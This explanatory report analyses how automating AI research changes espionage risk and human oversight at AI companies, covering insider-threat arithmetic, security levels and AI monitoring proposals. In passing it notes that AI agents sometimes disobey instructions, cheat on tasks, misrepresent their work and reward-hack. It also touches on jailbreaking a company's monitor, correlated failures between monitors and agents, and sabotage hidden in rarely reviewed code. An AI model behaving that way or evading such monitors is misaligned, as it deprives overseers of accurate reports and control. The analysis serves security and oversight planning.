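# How automating AI research affects security risks and human oversight of development

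## What AI research automation is, and the two effects it may have

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. The companies that build the most advanced models already do this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern", a system that can handle well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

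Handing AI research to AI systems could make a company both harder to spy on and harder to oversee. If machines do the work, fewer people need to see the company's secrets, so a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to bribe or trick, and fewer people are able to turn the systems to their own ends. But the people who do this work now also read the code, notice when a result looks wrong, and sometimes object to a decision. If they leave or lose access, some of that checking is lost.

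Automation won't necessarily have either effect. AI systems can have access too, and a company could keep its staff and move them from writing code to checking it. Much depends on which people stop doing which parts of the work.

### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. In the first, researchers think of ideas, such as a training technique worth trying or a possible cause of a model's odd behaviour, and decide which ones deserve computing time. Automating this stage means having AI systems generate, filter and rank ideas. In an early experiment that the paper cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts.

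Designing an experiment is mostly a matter of code and data, and this is where coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs) have made the most visible difference. They can also produce training material. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

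Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but for a large training run, researchers have to spread the work across many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in. An AI system can do some of the monitoring and troubleshooting. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found little data on how well this worked, but by August OpenAI listed monitoring runs among the uses of agents that had grown notably over the year.

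The next step is to interpret the results. AI systems draw the graphs and look for patterns across runs. Researchers also now routinely ask language models to judge outputs that a person would once have judged. Toner and colleagues describe this practice as massive in scale, with uses that include safety training and filtering training data. The conclusions inform the next round of ideas.

Automation has advanced unevenly across these stages. Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments running) from those of research scientists (forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results, allocating computing power), and they found AI systems most useful for engineering. Similarly, when OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of task, high-level planning made up a minimal share. That measure probably understates how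 much planning the agents do, since a decision about what to study next takes a few sentences and the code to study it may take thousands of lines. Still, the small share is consistent with OpenAI's description of the division of labour, in which people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides the most widely used scale for measuring how far automation has gone. It breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is an occasional convenience. At 2, it "assists", speeding up the task while a person still does most of the work and reviews everything. At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close direction while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it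 "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At 5, it is autonomous, with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated its own research on this scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and reached level 5 in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages, and Epoch AI concedes that ratings of this kind are quite subjective. The figure also does not directly measure staffing, since AI could lead a quarter of the work without the company employing a quarter fewer researchers or excluding a quarter of them from any of it.

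For oversight, the step from 3 to 4 probably matters more than the step from 2 to 3, because a person who combines the pieces has to understand each one well enough to make it fit, while a person who approves finished work can do so after barely looking at it. The rating is 4 whether or not that person reviews the work carefully.

### What there is to steal

A spy would especially want two assets from a company that does AI research. The first is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The second is algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These can improve training, improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model cheaper or better to run.

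Weights and insights need different kinds of protection, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Weights are a discrete digital object, so a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Insights are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a few sentences. One of the field's most valuable insights is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

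Model weights and training methods also differ in their value to a thief. Stolen weights can be used at once, without further research, but they are a single model that a better one will replace. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues roughly estimate how much better methods contribute. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold per year.

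Privileged access here means authorised access to model weights or to a substantial part of the most valuable current research secrets. Knowing one minor trick is not enough, but an engineer who can copy the weights has privileged access even if they could not explain how the model was trained.

### The people through whom secrets escape

The human attack surface is all the people through whom an adversary could obtain secrets or access, whether by bribing, coercing or deceiving them or by exploiting their carelessness. It also includes people without privileged access. An assistant or contractor who knows nothing of value may still have a password that helps an adversary reach someone who does, and former employees may still remember secrets.

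An insider is a person or AI system with legitimate access that could be used to cause harm. Human insiders fall into three kinds, and the difference lies in why the secret gets out:

- A willing insider chooses to pass it on, for money, out of loyalty to another country or out of a grudge. Someone whom an adversary has placed in the company as a job candidate also belongs here.
- A coerced insider gives it up under threat, as in extortion.
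- A careless insider never means to give anything away. He or she talks too freely at a conference, or answers a friendly stranger's well-chosen questions. Intelligence officers call that last technique elicitation.

Background checks may screen out some willing insiders, but they do much less about a loyal researcher who likes to talk about work. All three can give away only what they know or can reach, so limiting their knowledge and access reduces the damage in every case.

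AI systems belong in the definition of an insider because they increasingly have the same access as staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase and shows one team's secrets to a member of another team who isn't authorized to see them. If a company replaces a hundred engineers with agents that can read everything the engineers could, its total number of insiders may not fall, because the agents are insiders too.

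Espionage is the acquisition of secrets or weights by an outside party. Insider misuse occurs when someone with access uses the company's internal AI systems for ends that the organisation has not authorised or that harm others. For example, an employee might have an unreleased model break into computers. Nothing has to leave the company, so monitoring for large outgoing files would not detect it. The definition also covers executives, since a use that harms others counts even when the people in charge approve of it. Reducing the number of people with access should reduce the number who could misuse the systems, but also the number who might see a colleague doing so.

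### Attackers and security levels

How hard it is to spy on a company depends on who is trying. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and pairs each class with a security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take both scales from an earlier RAND report on model weights. The resources in the table are roughly the upper end for each class.

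| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
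| OC4: standard operations of leading state-level institutions | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

RAND puts insiders in the third class, even though a disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars to spend, because robust defence against them takes an investment comparable to that needed against others in the class. Insiders' access makes up for their lack of money and skill. One of RAND's examples is a senior member of the research team, so a company at level 2 has no good reason to expect to stop its own senior researchers from stealing. The top two classes can draw on people with experience in human intelligence, so a state may target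 employees as well as servers. An attack that combines the two is harder to place on the scale than either alone.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the burden rises steeply. RAND regards levels 1 and 2 as ordinary good practice for protecting insights. Level 3 adds formal data classification, a programme to detect insider threats and networks divided into separate segments. At levels 4 and 5, a company might need isolated, shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

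All of this involves compartmentalisation, which means dividing information and systems so that each person or AI system can reach only what its task needs. The levels were designed to measure protection against theft and leakage, not misuse, so a company could score well on them even if the few people with access used that access however they liked.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of the research process as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs the actor wants, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Both understanding and control are necessary, so a manager who can stop a training run but cannot tell whether anything is wrong with it lacks oversight, as does a researcher who sees the problem but has nobody to tell.

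They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much the organisation could provide, given its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The third is how much oversight it actually achieves. The oversight gap is

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

The formula does not include capacity, though capacity limits what an organisation can achieve. Suppose a team's output needs 100 hours of competent review a week. The staff could manage 70 hours, but deadlines are tight and they do only 40, which leaves a gap of 60. The staff lack the capacity for 30 of those hours and chose not to do the other 30. Hiring reviewers would help only with the first 30.

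Hours are a crude measure of oversight, because an hour from someone who no longer understands the code is worth less than an hour from its author. Demand for oversight is also hard to measure, because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level. For the same reason, it is easier to tell whether automation has widened or narrowed the gap than to measure the gap's size. Automation could do either, depending for instance on whether researchers spend the time they save on checking and whether AI systems make more or fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

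### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Automation could mean "fewer people" in at least three senses: fewer employees, fewer people with privileged access, or fewer people reviewing the work. People discussing automation often treat these as one quantity. Chan and colleagues propose separate measures for researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, and the permissions AI systems hold, which makes sense because each can change while the others stay the same.

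The security effect depends mainly on the second number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the risk of theft or leakage to rise with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight, regardless of the size of the payroll. The oversight effect depends mainly on the third number, how much each reviewer understands, and how much there is to review.

A company might have 3,000 employees, of whom 500 have privileged access, and 200 of those 500 regularly review research. If it lays off 1,000 people who had no privileged access and reviewed nothing, headcount falls by a third, but the number of prime targets for spies and the amount of review stay the same. If it lays off nobody but gives the 200 reviewers ten times as much AI-written code to read, security is no better and oversight is probably much worse. If it instead withdraws access from 400 of the 500, the number of prime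 targets drops to 100, but at most 100 people can then review the most sensitive work, because people cannot check what they are not allowed to see.

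## The argument that fewer people means fewer leaks

If everyone who knows a secret has some small chance of passing it on, a company can lower its risk by telling fewer people. Automation makes that possible because the company needs fewer people to do the research.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean (2025) quantified this argument. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress in which two invented companies stand for the leading developers in the United States and China. Dean's figures are predictions made in April 2025 for a version of events in which the two countries race each other, and they do not describe the staffing of any real company.

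### Dean's forecast

Dean counts employees as having privileged access if they are authorised to see more than 10% (two kilobytes, or about a page) of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive text from the past 30 days. Compromised employees are those with privileged access who are actively leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion. The forecast doesn't include people who leak by accident.

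These are Dean's figures for the American company, with the rate that they imply:

| Date | People with privileged access | Compromised | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The number of people grows while the company is hiring, then falls sharply within a few months. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027, and the US government starts helping with security. By then AI systems do enough of the research that the company can dismiss some staff and shut many others out of the most sensitive work. Automation makes the cut possible, but the theft is much of the reason for it. In Dean's account, the cut alone does not make the secrets safe, because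 reaching the highest security level also requires relocating researchers, disconnecting networks from the outside, and using AI systems that are better at surveillance than people.

Headcount matters more for protecting research secrets than for protecting weights. Dean estimated that the weights of a leading model would take up about 8 terabytes by the end of 2026. However many people a company employs, it can slow the theft of a file that large by closing high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. A useful secret may take up only a kilobyte, so an employee can memorise it.

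The rate of compromise is the weakest number in the forecast. Dean starts from 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raises it to 1% as foreign intelligence services take more interest. A poll of ten participants in a January 2025 security forecasting session gives these rates some support. They estimated a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project had selected its staff to avoid this, and a 32% chance for a Chinese project. In an earlier poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030.

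These are small groups of people who chose to attend AI security workshops, and there is little evidence to check their answers against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean thefts are rare, or that victims haven't noticed or disclosed them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being compromised, and that one person's being compromised makes it no more or less likely that another is. The chance that all of them are loyal is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

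P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table gives the result for Dean's headcounts. The top row uses a rate of 0.36%, which is implied by the poll's answer of 51% for 200 people.

| Chance per person | 2,000 people | 200 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | over 99% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.5% | over 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 1% | over 99% | 87% | 63% |
| 2% | over 99% | 98% | 87% |

If each person has a 1% chance of being a spy, cutting access from 2,000 people to 200 lowers the chance of having at least one spy only from near certainty to 87%, but it lowers the expected number of spies from 20 to 2. How much that helps depends on how much each spy knows. If any one person can leak everything of value, the company would have to cut access to about ten people to bring the risk below 10%. If each person knows a different part, losing two parts is far better than losing twenty. Cutting access therefore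 helps most in a company that already compartmentalises information.

Dean's figure of zero spies in December 2027 is more optimistic than the formula's result. Even if each person has only a 0.5% chance of being compromised, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the remaining 100 is. Dean assumes that the last spy loses access when the group shrinks from 200 to 100. If the company chose at random whom to keep, there would be a 50% chance of that happening. Good vetting would raise that chance, but a spy who was also an excellent researcher would be among the last to lose access.

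The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Spies recruit their friends, and a flaw in a company's vetting could let in several people at once. For a given average rate of spies, such clustering makes it less likely that there are any but more likely that there are several. In an extreme case, 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and each team has a 1% chance of being entirely compromised and is otherwise entirely loyal. The chance of at least one spy is then about 10%, compared with 63% under independence, but any company with a spy would have at least ten.

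Withdrawing access also doesn't erase what people remember. If a company shuts out 1,800 people, all of them still know what they learned before then, and those it dismissed may be angry. Dean's definition avoids this problem by counting only the past month's secrets. That is reasonable if research moves so fast that old secrets soon lose their value, but much less so if the most valuable ideas stay valuable for years.

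The formula measures how likely a compromise is, but not how much damage it would do. Suppose 200 people can each reveal a tenth of a company's secrets. If 1% of people are spies, the company should expect two, who could together take at most a fifth of the secrets. If it cuts the group to 100 but each person now needs to see half of the secrets, it should expect one spy, who could take half. Automation could widen each person's access in this way, because someone who directs many AI agents may need to see more than someone who writes a single component. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that internal AI models amplify the harm a malicious insider can do. Four people with access to a company's best model could therefore be more dangerous than forty without it.

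### Giving the dangerous access to AI systems

Dean mostly assumes that automation lets a company restrict access. A June 2024 post, *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, explains how this might work. It comes from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may not be trustworthy.

Some jobs require access that a person could abuse. A system administrator, for example, can run commands that copy or delete almost anything. If an AI system can do this work, the company can remove the administrator's access and have them make requests in plain English instead. Redwood calls this "trust displacement". A skilled spy could write a harmful command that a monitor wouldn't recognize as harmful, but would find it harder to get the AI system to write that command through an innocent-looking request.

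AI systems could also make narrow permissions practical. Compartmentalisation needs detailed rules about who can access what, and writing them is tedious. This is why SELinux, a set of tools for setting very detailed permissions on Linux computers, has few users outside the military. An AI system could write a hundred lines of permissions for one script, run the script, find which permissions were missing and add them, fast enough that nobody had to wait.

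The same post proposes that an AI system read every command that employees enter, together with its context. The system would block the most suspicious commands and alert a colleague, and it would flag less suspicious ones for later review. Companies already require a second person's approval for some sensitive actions, but having people check everything this way would be too expensive. Cheap AI labour would also let a company investigate many more of the alerts from its security software.

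Trust displacement and narrow permissions reduce *n*, the number of people who can reach a given secret. Monitoring leaves *n* unchanged but lowers the chance that a compromised person gets anything out. If 200 people have access, each has a 1% chance of being compromised, and monitoring stops three quarters of those who are, the chance of at least one successful leak is 39%. Cutting the group to 50 without monitoring would give about the same chance, but monitoring lets all 200 people keep seeing the research. However, monitoring the company's computers can't stop someone from leaking text they have memorised.

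A product released in 2025 shows that part of this is feasible now. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes an interface from the start-up Thinking Machines that lets researchers train a model on someone else's servers. The researchers choose the data and write the training algorithm. The servers do the calculations and adjust a small set of add-on weights, which the researchers can download, while the main model stays on the servers. The post's guess is that 90% of the researchers at leading companies who do this kind of work run their programs on machines that hold the full weights, where they could save a copy and smuggle it out in pieces.

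According to the post, most of these researchers could use an interface instead of accessing the weights directly. An interface works well for research on new training environments. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work with early, less capable versions, and much research on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) uses small models. The main exception is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which requires the weights themselves. RAND (2024) had also observed that most uses of a model don't require the ability to read its full weights. If one researcher in ten still needed direct access, a company with 2,000 such people would be down to 200, about the size of Dean's cut, without anyone leaving or AI taking over any jobs. But this protects only the weights and, to some extent, the model's design, because the researchers still know their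 own training methods.

All of Redwood's mechanisms rely on AI systems that are not themselves trying to cause a leak. The 2024 post acknowledges this but sets the danger aside, and its author is "very unsure" whether the techniques would radically reduce risk overall. The post does discuss jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its rules. An employee who tries one on the company's monitor may be fired after the first failure, so a spy can't refine the attack over many attempts as an outsider might. The spy could still practise on public models at home, though, and someone with access to the weights could practise on the monitor itself, which makes weight access a good candidate to restrict first.

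### Attackers can concentrate on those who remain

When fewer people have access, an intelligence service can spend more on each of them. The most capable class of attacker in RAND's classification has up to $1 billion for an operation. That is $500,000 per person if 2,000 people have access, but $10 million per person if only 100 do, which is enough for a long personal approach to each.

If attackers' extra effort doubles the rate of compromise, halving the group doesn't reduce the risk, since 100 people at 2% carry the same 87% risk as 200 people at 1%. In Dean's forecast, attackers try much harder to compromise staff as the group shrinks, but the company's tighter control of its staff roughly offsets this, so the rate stays about level for a time. That is a judgement about how two unknown quantities compare, and the polls don't test it.

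Attackers would find it harder to offset a large staff cut than a small one. If a company went from 2,000 people to 100, attackers would have to raise the share who are spies from 1% to 20% to keep the same expected number. Money probably can't raise it that far, because some people will refuse any offer and each approach risks exposing the operation. But if attackers need only one spy, a rate of 3% gives them a 95% chance of having at least one among the 100.

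The company can also concentrate its security efforts on fewer people. Interviewing the friends and former colleagues of 100 employees is manageable, while doing so for 2,000 is a huge undertaking. The company can also require two people to approve any operation on the model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, proposes this rule. If each employee has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that a group of 100 contains at least two compromised people is 26%, and a theft would require two of them to be the ones approving the same operation.

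Attackers may also switch from researchers to other targets. Dean thought that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get important insights out of a leading company. Removing researchers' access doesn't protect against such bribes or against attacks on the AI systems that now do the researchers' work.

### Stolen weights become more valuable

The more AI research a model can do, the more a thief gains by stealing it. A model that can carry out this research gives the thief something closer to a research staff than a copy of a commercial product. Thiergart and colleagues expect the economic value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company, and they think this gives states strong incentives to steal such models or to keep rivals from having them.

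The size of that staff depends on computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A thief with a tenth of the computing power could still run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands.

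Google DeepMind's safety framework already reflects this concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the framework recommends security level 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. The framework's reason for level 4 is that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to develop much more powerful ones quickly.

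*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues the opposite. Suppose companies stop increasing their spending on training and instead have each model do far more computation per use. A thief would then avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the running costs, which would be much larger at scale. The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also falls about fourfold each year, so the theft saves less and less.

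This is a good argument against assuming that weights always gain value, but it depends on valuing a stolen model at the cost of training another one. The model is worth more than that to a thief who doesn't know how to train one, or who needs it a year earlier. High running costs would deter a criminal gang more than a government with its own large data centres, so they might reduce the number of thieves without deterring the most capable ones.

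If a company is going to automate its research anyway, it's safer to give 100 people access to the weights than 200, and the rising value of the weights strengthens the case for the cut. But if someone claims that automation itself improves security because it allows the cut, they also have to count the added damage a theft would do. At a rate of 1% per person, going from 200 people to 100 lowers the risk from 87% to 63%. A 37% increase in the damage from a theft would be enough to cancel that reduction, even before counting any extra effort thieves make because the weights are worth more.

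### Copies of one model share its flaws

A company that replaces employees with AI systems has to give those systems access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025) that this will make them insiders who are hard to guard against. Companies can guard against their many users with fixed automatic rules because users need to do only a few things. Engineers need broad access, so companies rely on human review, which is practical because there are few engineers. AI workers will probably need broad access and also outnumber the people watching them.

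AI agents that replace employees may also all fail together. Employees have different histories, so a bribe that tempts one will offend another, but agents running on one model have the same weights, so an input that tricks one may trick them all, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns. An adversary who had corrupted the training data would likewise have corrupted every copy. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee analyse the same problem for AI agents in finance. In their model, adding more agents doesn't dilute a fault that all of them share. If an attack costs the same however many agents there are, while the gain grows with their number, a larger group is a more attractive target.

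The insider formula can include this. Let *q* be the chance that the model is compromised, in which case every copy is. Suppose a company starts with 200 people at a rate of 0.5% and no AI systems with privileged access, then replaces 100 of the people with agents. The chance that everything stays secure was 0.995^200. It is now (1 − *q*) × 0.995^100. The change pays only if the second number is larger, which means that

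*q* < 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

The threshold is the chance that at least one of the 100 people who left was compromised. A company that replaced ten people would need *q* below 5%, while one that replaced 1,800 would reduce its risk on this measure with almost any *q*. Nobody has a good estimate of *q*, which has to cover tampering by outsiders, jailbreaks and a model that pursues aims of its own. A value below 39% seems plausible, but a compromised model could pass on everything that any of its copies can reach, so a company might reasonably prefer a 39% chance of one disloyal engineer to a much smaller chance of a compromised model.

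The calculation also assumes that agents get access because they replace people who had it. If a company's agents already read the whole codebase alongside the staff, *q* is part of the risk both before and after people are removed, so removing them lowers the risk whatever the value of *q*. The concern applies to a company that gives agents new access in order to remove a few people.

Shared flaws are a particular problem for the monitoring Redwood proposes if the monitor runs on the same model as the agents it watches. Using a competitor's model as the monitor helps less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that models' errors become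 more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

However, agents may not need as much access as the people they replace, as several commenters on Shlegeris's post pointed out. A person who had to request permission for every file would find the job intolerable, but an AI system can ask a thousand times a day without much delay. If each agent receives only the access its current task requires, an attacker who tricks one agent gets only that access. An attacker who can trick the model itself still gets the access given for every task it is working on. The company also can't respond as it would to one bad employee, because withdrawing a faulty model stops every agent that runs on it, whereas dismissing one developer out of a hundred removes only 1% of its developers.

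## The argument that fewer people means weaker oversight

If a company cuts privileged access from 2,000 people to 100, spies have fewer targets, but the company also loses 1,900 people who might have spotted a bug, questioned a result or refused an order. Having fewer people to spot bugs would matter even if everyone at the company were honest, and the loss of people who might refuse orders matters most when the danger comes from the company's own leaders.

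*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) lists ways automation could widen the oversight gap (the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets) and ways it could narrow it. Most effects on one list have a rough counterpart on the other, and there is little data on which are larger.

### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Most directly, a company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people who can review its work. But researchers who no longer write routine code or watch over experiments could spend that time on review. Chan and colleagues point out, however, that a company could instead use the time to make its models more capable, which would speed up progress and increase the need for oversight. A company might also keep its researchers, or even hire more, until automation is nearly complete, because people who can do the remaining tasks become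 more valuable.

Researchers who stop writing code also lose some of the knowledge they need to check it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because its operators get out of practice. But AI agents leave much better records than human engineers, who leave a finished program and a few comments. An agent's logs can include every command it ran and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons toward an answer. These records can make up for a reviewer's absence during the work, but they are less useful to a reviewer who can no longer recognize mistakes.

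Losing touch with the details doesn't always weaken oversight. Most programmers never look at the low-level instructions that a processor runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, notes that higher-level languages have let programmers write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. But programmers can ignore low-level instructions because compilers, the programs that produce them, rarely make mistakes. AI agents are not yet that dependable. According to the paper, they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

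Agents also produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to check. *Comprehension Audits* argues that this volume could overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce anything that experts can't understand. It quotes a prediction by Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company in that position can slow down, review less or find a faster way to review, and competition discourages it from slowing down. Continuous monitoring may be the faster way. A company can use other AI systems to watch everything an agent does, a level of supervision that few employees would accept.

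Some results may be hard to understand no matter how much time the reviewer has. An AI system might justify a new training method with unfamiliar mathematics. It might also make mistakes unlike the ones people make, and existing tests and review procedures may be worse at catching those. AI tools could explain a difficult result, but the reviewer would then be relying on the explanation.

More capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people, which would reduce the need for review. But they might instead make more, for example because an adversary has tampered with their training data, or because they find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted (reward hacking). Even if mistakes become rarer, each could do more harm. If progress speeds up, a single decision to train the next model could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

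### How fast the stakes could rise

The September paper by Chan and colleagues estimates how much progress could speed up. Its subject is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. The paper assumes that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also means more labour, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

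Estimates from three fields of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months. During a five-week safety review, the company would then make about as much progress as it now makes in a year, unless it stopped work while it waited.

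The estimate is very uncertain. For two of the three fields, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. But even a much smaller acceleration would be a problem for a company whose reviewers were already behind.

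### A worked example of review capacity

Suppose 500 people at a company each spend 8 hours a week on review, and their 4,000 hours are just enough to cover all of the company's research output. AI agents then increase that output tenfold.

| Reviewers | Hours each per week | Hours available | Hours needed | Share of output reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, original output | 8 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
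| 500, ten times the output | 8 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| 100, ten times the output | 8 | 800 | 40,000 | 2% |
| 100, ten times the output | 40 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| 500, ten times the output | 40 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |

If the company keeps 100 reviewers at 8 hours a week, AI tools would have to cut the human time per item fifty-fold to restore full coverage. An item that took an hour would have to take 72 seconds, so the tools would be doing nearly all of the reviewing. If the company keeps all 500 staff and has them do only review, the tools need only halve the time per item. Automation causes the tenfold increase in output, but how much of it goes unreviewed depends heavily on how many staff the company keeps and how much of their time they spend reviewing.

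Fewer errors could make up for some of the missing review. Suppose a company originally produced 1,000 items a week, 5% of them had a serious error, and reviewers read everything and caught 80% of the errors. Ten bad items got through each week. If the company now produces 10,000 items a week and reviewers read only 2% of them, nearly every error gets through. The error rate would have to fall to about 1% to keep the same share of bad items in the output, and to about 0.1% to keep the same number. The share probably matters more for small bugs that slow down research, but the number matters more if a single bad item could ruin a model's safety training.

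Reviewers can also choose which changes to read. A change to the code that trains the next model deserves more attention than a change to the colours in a chart, so reviewing a well-chosen 2% of changes could cover much of the risk from honest mistakes. It would do less against deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur would hide the harmful change in code that reviewers are likely to skip, such as the code for the chart.

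Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a different setting, a single US government project to build AI that matches people in every cognitive area. She estimates that if automation made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours on review, or more. Like the table, this assumes that the hours needed grow in proportion to output. At the example company, it would mean 120,000 hours a week, or 3,000 people reviewing full time. The true figure could be higher, since each reviewer must also keep up with changes elsewhere, or much lower if AI tools work well.

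Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project. A company could derive such a limit from its review capacity. If the 500 people review full time with tools that halve the work, they can cover ten times the original output, so a company that insisted on full human review would have to cap output at that level.

### Relying on summaries

If enough AI agents do research, no realistic number of reviewers could read everything they write. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) considers 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people can read. Lermen projects that this ratio will reach about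 a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power.

The first ratio may be much too high. The September paper by Chan and colleagues cites a test of AI research skills in which models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10,000 agents working around the clock would write about 15 billion tokens a day, roughly 150 times what Lermen's thousand readers could manage. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. A supervisor also doesn't need to read every token, just as a manager doesn't need to hear an employee's every thought. But even at a ratio of ten, people could read only a tenth of the output.

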